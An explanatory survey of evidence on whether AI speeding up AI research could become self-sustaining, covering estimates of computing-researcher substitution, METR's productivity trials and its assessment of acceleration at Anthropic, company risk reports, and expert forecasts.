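Suppose K and L both start at 1, and L then grows a hundredfold while K stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even infinitely many researchers could only double it.

If σ is above 1, an explosion only requires r to be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, fixed computing caps research effort, and an explosion can only happen if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

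They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a firm responds by using much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. The estimate was σ = 2.58, well above 1.

But these companies' models have also grown much larger, so an experiment near the size of the best models needs more computing than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is possible, depending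 on whether one counts raw computing or experiments.

The data are too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the employee numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of research to training computing of 9 to 1 rather than 1 to 3, although the two figures may define experiments differently.

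The dispute is partly about how much researchers can learn about a large model from small experiments. If ideas that work on small models usually work on large ones, a company can test many ideas with the computers it has. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions. But some ideas help only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them. Companies could give randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra computing to measure how much a lack of computing limits research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

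### Other bottlenecks

Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Training on automatically checked answers can partly replace this text, and should work fairly well for AI research, because researchers can often test quickly whether a change improves a model. It works less well in biology, where an experiment may take months.

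An explosion could therefore remain narrow, with AI becoming extremely good at making algorithms more efficient but improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Even progress on algorithms could come in spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one by a factor of a hundred but can't improve the other. Training then needs just over half as much computing as before, and improving the first process further would save almost nothing.

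More computers would relieve some of these bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) argues that automation can offset diminishing returns in two ways. Advances in one area of research can raise productivity in others, and higher economic output can pay for more research. The economic route is slower because it requires earning the money, building the factories and making the chips.

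Most estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback has to be while people still do part of it. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes algorithms about 15% more efficient. If the return to research is 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. In that case, the process can sustain its own acceleration only if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

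They estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. Both numbers are rough. If the return to research were 2.1 instead of 1, as the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already exceed it.

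## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues' 9% relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people judge this badly. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which of their 246 tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

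In a follow-up with newer AI tools from late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect. The true speedup could be much larger, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks where it helps most. This bias grows as AI becomes more useful.

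### What engineers report and what they produce

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on self-reports, which are unreliable. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Value can rise less than speed when the extra work is less useful, as when someone writes three reports in the time one used to take but only the first is worth reading.

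Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report.

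Such numbers are hard to believe if taken literally. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes what even a fourfold gain would require. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as a technical staff that did four hours of work every hour, in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding. Redwood considered that very unlikely. People who call themselves four times as productive may be thinking only of the tasks they gave to the AI.

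The amount of code engineers add can be measured without relying on self-reports. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in earlier years. The company warns that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that the extra code would still make researchers more than twice as productive if each line is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

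A simple formula shows how such a calculation can work. Suppose that research output depends on code C and other work W as

output = C^a × W^(1−a)

where a is the weight of coding. If C rises eightfold and W stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is 2.8 if a is a half, but only 1.7 if a is a quarter. And if AI writes ten lines where a person would have written five, the increase in C is partly an illusion.

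### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of Claude's part in its AI research. By this measure, the share of the work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model may share the blind spots of the model whose work it rates, as Zenil's comparison of model families suggests. Outsiders also can't check the ratings against the work.

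Claude's share of the work also differs from the speedup it produces. If people spent no time on the 26% that Claude leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. The futurist Ramez Naam points out that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's graph, but completes none of them entirely on its own.

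Naam finds a similar pattern at OpenAI. The company recorded how often its models finished real research tasks without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. On tasks of under 15 minutes, the models succeeded 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that this length had changed little by July. On METR's standard coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the same success rate at three hours, 12 times as long.

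Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he admits the two measures aren't directly comparable. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while a research task may depend on months of conversations that the model never saw. OpenAI's figures may also understate what the models could do, since a researcher who steps in early never finds out whether the model would have recovered. But the figures show that people were still stepping in, even on short tasks.

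Both companies' data cover only parts of research projects. Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers by human researchers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

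Two cases are very few, and the authors who judged them had already answered the questions themselves, so they were well informed but perhaps not lenient. The leading machine-learning conferences also accept only roughly a quarter of submissions, so two typical papers by people would both be rejected more than half the time. The useful finding is that the engineering worked but experts didn't find the research good enough. This fits the view that people's share of the work is shrinking towards deciding what to try and what the results mean.

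### Whether AI is improving faster

If AI is speeding up AI research, AI should be improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. But coding agents barely existed then, so AI research assistants are an unlikely cause. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success.

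Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, an index built from unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. By September 2026 Epoch put the index's growth since late 2024 at about 14 points a year, close to the 15 it had found at the end of 2025. The public record therefore shows one acceleration, in 2024, and no clear second one by the time companies were using AI for much of their research.

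In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview looked like the possible start of an acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the index, called AECI, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable, was only one point above the trend. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, since Mythos was a single model and might owe its lead to an unusually large increase in training compute.

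The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

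This conclusion draws partly on AECI scores, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had access to three unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that without unreleased models, one could still see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady trend. This helps explain why Epoch's index, which relies on publicly available models, shows no second acceleration.

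According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and is 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

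The acceleration is a ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier one, so an unusually slow start would exaggerate it. If Anthropic's true earlier rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raises the possibility of a slow start, and also that AECI may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. The estimate could also be too low if the automation of more research tasks is already speeding progress up further.

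Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in their November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A speedup in research could have causes other than AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. Other possible causes are more staff, more computing for experiments, and good ideas that people had without AI's help. METR thinks such factors played a large part in late 2025.

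The guess seems to conflict with the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document Anthropic published on the model's abilities and risks. The company found there that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. But a doubled pace is different from a doubling due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised it to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

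times the old pace. AI's contribution alone would amount to a doubling only if the overall pace were at least 2.25 times the old one. METR's range includes such values, but its central estimate is lower.

Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card. Anthropic reported 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. A few months of fast progress may not count as sustained, so Anthropic could accept METR's estimate for October and still stand by what it wrote in September.

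In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", omitting some of its uncertainty about the figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

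The exact number matters because Anthropic has tied its safety commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is hard to apply because a test with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot reliably distinguish 1.9 from 2.1.

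METR's figure of 80% is also very hard to check, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR accepts that readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It took no payment for the work, but Anthropic invited it and decided what it could publish.

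As a rough check using the staff polls, suppose people really are 12 times as productive and this has raised the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7. If each doubling of productivity has the same effect, one doubling speeds progress up by only about 16%. Either the polls' figures are far too high, or research depends mainly on something other than people's time, such as computers for experiments. Both are probably true to some extent.

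### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI tools could double the speed of research once and then add nothing more, so a doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' figure is 9%, and they think 15% is necessary, so the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam estimates a factor of 5 to 10. Both calculations date from September 2026, so a few months of progress can't explain the difference. The estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly ideas get harder to find and on rough figures for how much AI helps, and the data are consistent with both. Naam writes that he could easily be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

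The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion closer to Naam's. According to a summary of their work on the economics blog Noahpinion, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. We would expect this if much of the acceleration came from companies spending more, and that spending can't keep growing at the recent rate for many more years.

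By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both fields a system can check its answers and practise thousands of times. In mathematics, he says, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and never sleeps. Since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, each automated researcher would do roughly 42 times as much work as a human one. Patel puts the figure at about 50.

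The comparison with mathematics is weaker for ideas that help only at large scale, because an AI that thinks ten times as fast still has to wait just as long for a big training run to finish. METR saw no sign that computing power, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this finding either.

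These measurements bear much more directly on Thorstad's position than on Landgrebe and Smith's. Thorstad doubts that AI could sustain extreme growth, so a pace that doubled every year would be strong evidence against his view. But one doubling, with people still in charge, is a small part of the growth he doubts.

Landgrebe and Smith can accept all these measurements, because the gains are on well-specified tasks and they have never denied that machines do well at those. They would predict the absence of fully autonomous research in Anthropic's graph, but so would someone who expected full automation in 2028. No number of failed attempts can show that such research is impossible, but if AI achieved it, that could refute them, perhaps starting with their premise that only an AGI could drive a Singularity.

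### Stated probabilities

The measurements leave much open, so some people have asked experts for probabilities. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of those asked gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

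The question concerns what would follow if AI did nearly all the research, not whether it ever will. Publishing papers about AI doesn't make people good at forecasting it, either. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording. The survey also predates nearly all the evidence about coding agents.

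In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. It defines a progress multiplier as the number of weeks of algorithmic research without AI that would match one week with AI. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 by March 2027, when AI can do all the coding that the best human engineers do. These dates make the scenario easy to check, though it isn't an estimate of how likely the events are.

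Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding means that reality is several months ahead of the scenario. METR measured progress from all sources, but the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms, so comparing them requires a conversion. Suppose that half of all progress normally comes from better algorithms and half from more computing, and that AI doesn't affect the computing half. AI must then make algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast to make overall progress 1.8 times as fast. That would put the multiplier in October 2026 close to the scenario's figure for January 2027. But with METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace, and AI again responsible for 80% of the increase, the multiplier is about 1.5, which the scenario had reached by early 2026. Naam looks at how long OpenAI's models can work alone and finds that reality is far behind the scenario.

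In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI, not an intelligence explosion. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such AI exists before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expects it in 2047. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

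The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The other 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, that it arrives but most of the panel can't agree that it has, or that it never arrives. The median expert therefore gave at most a 20% chance to AGI never arriving, the outcome Landgrebe and Smith consider certain.
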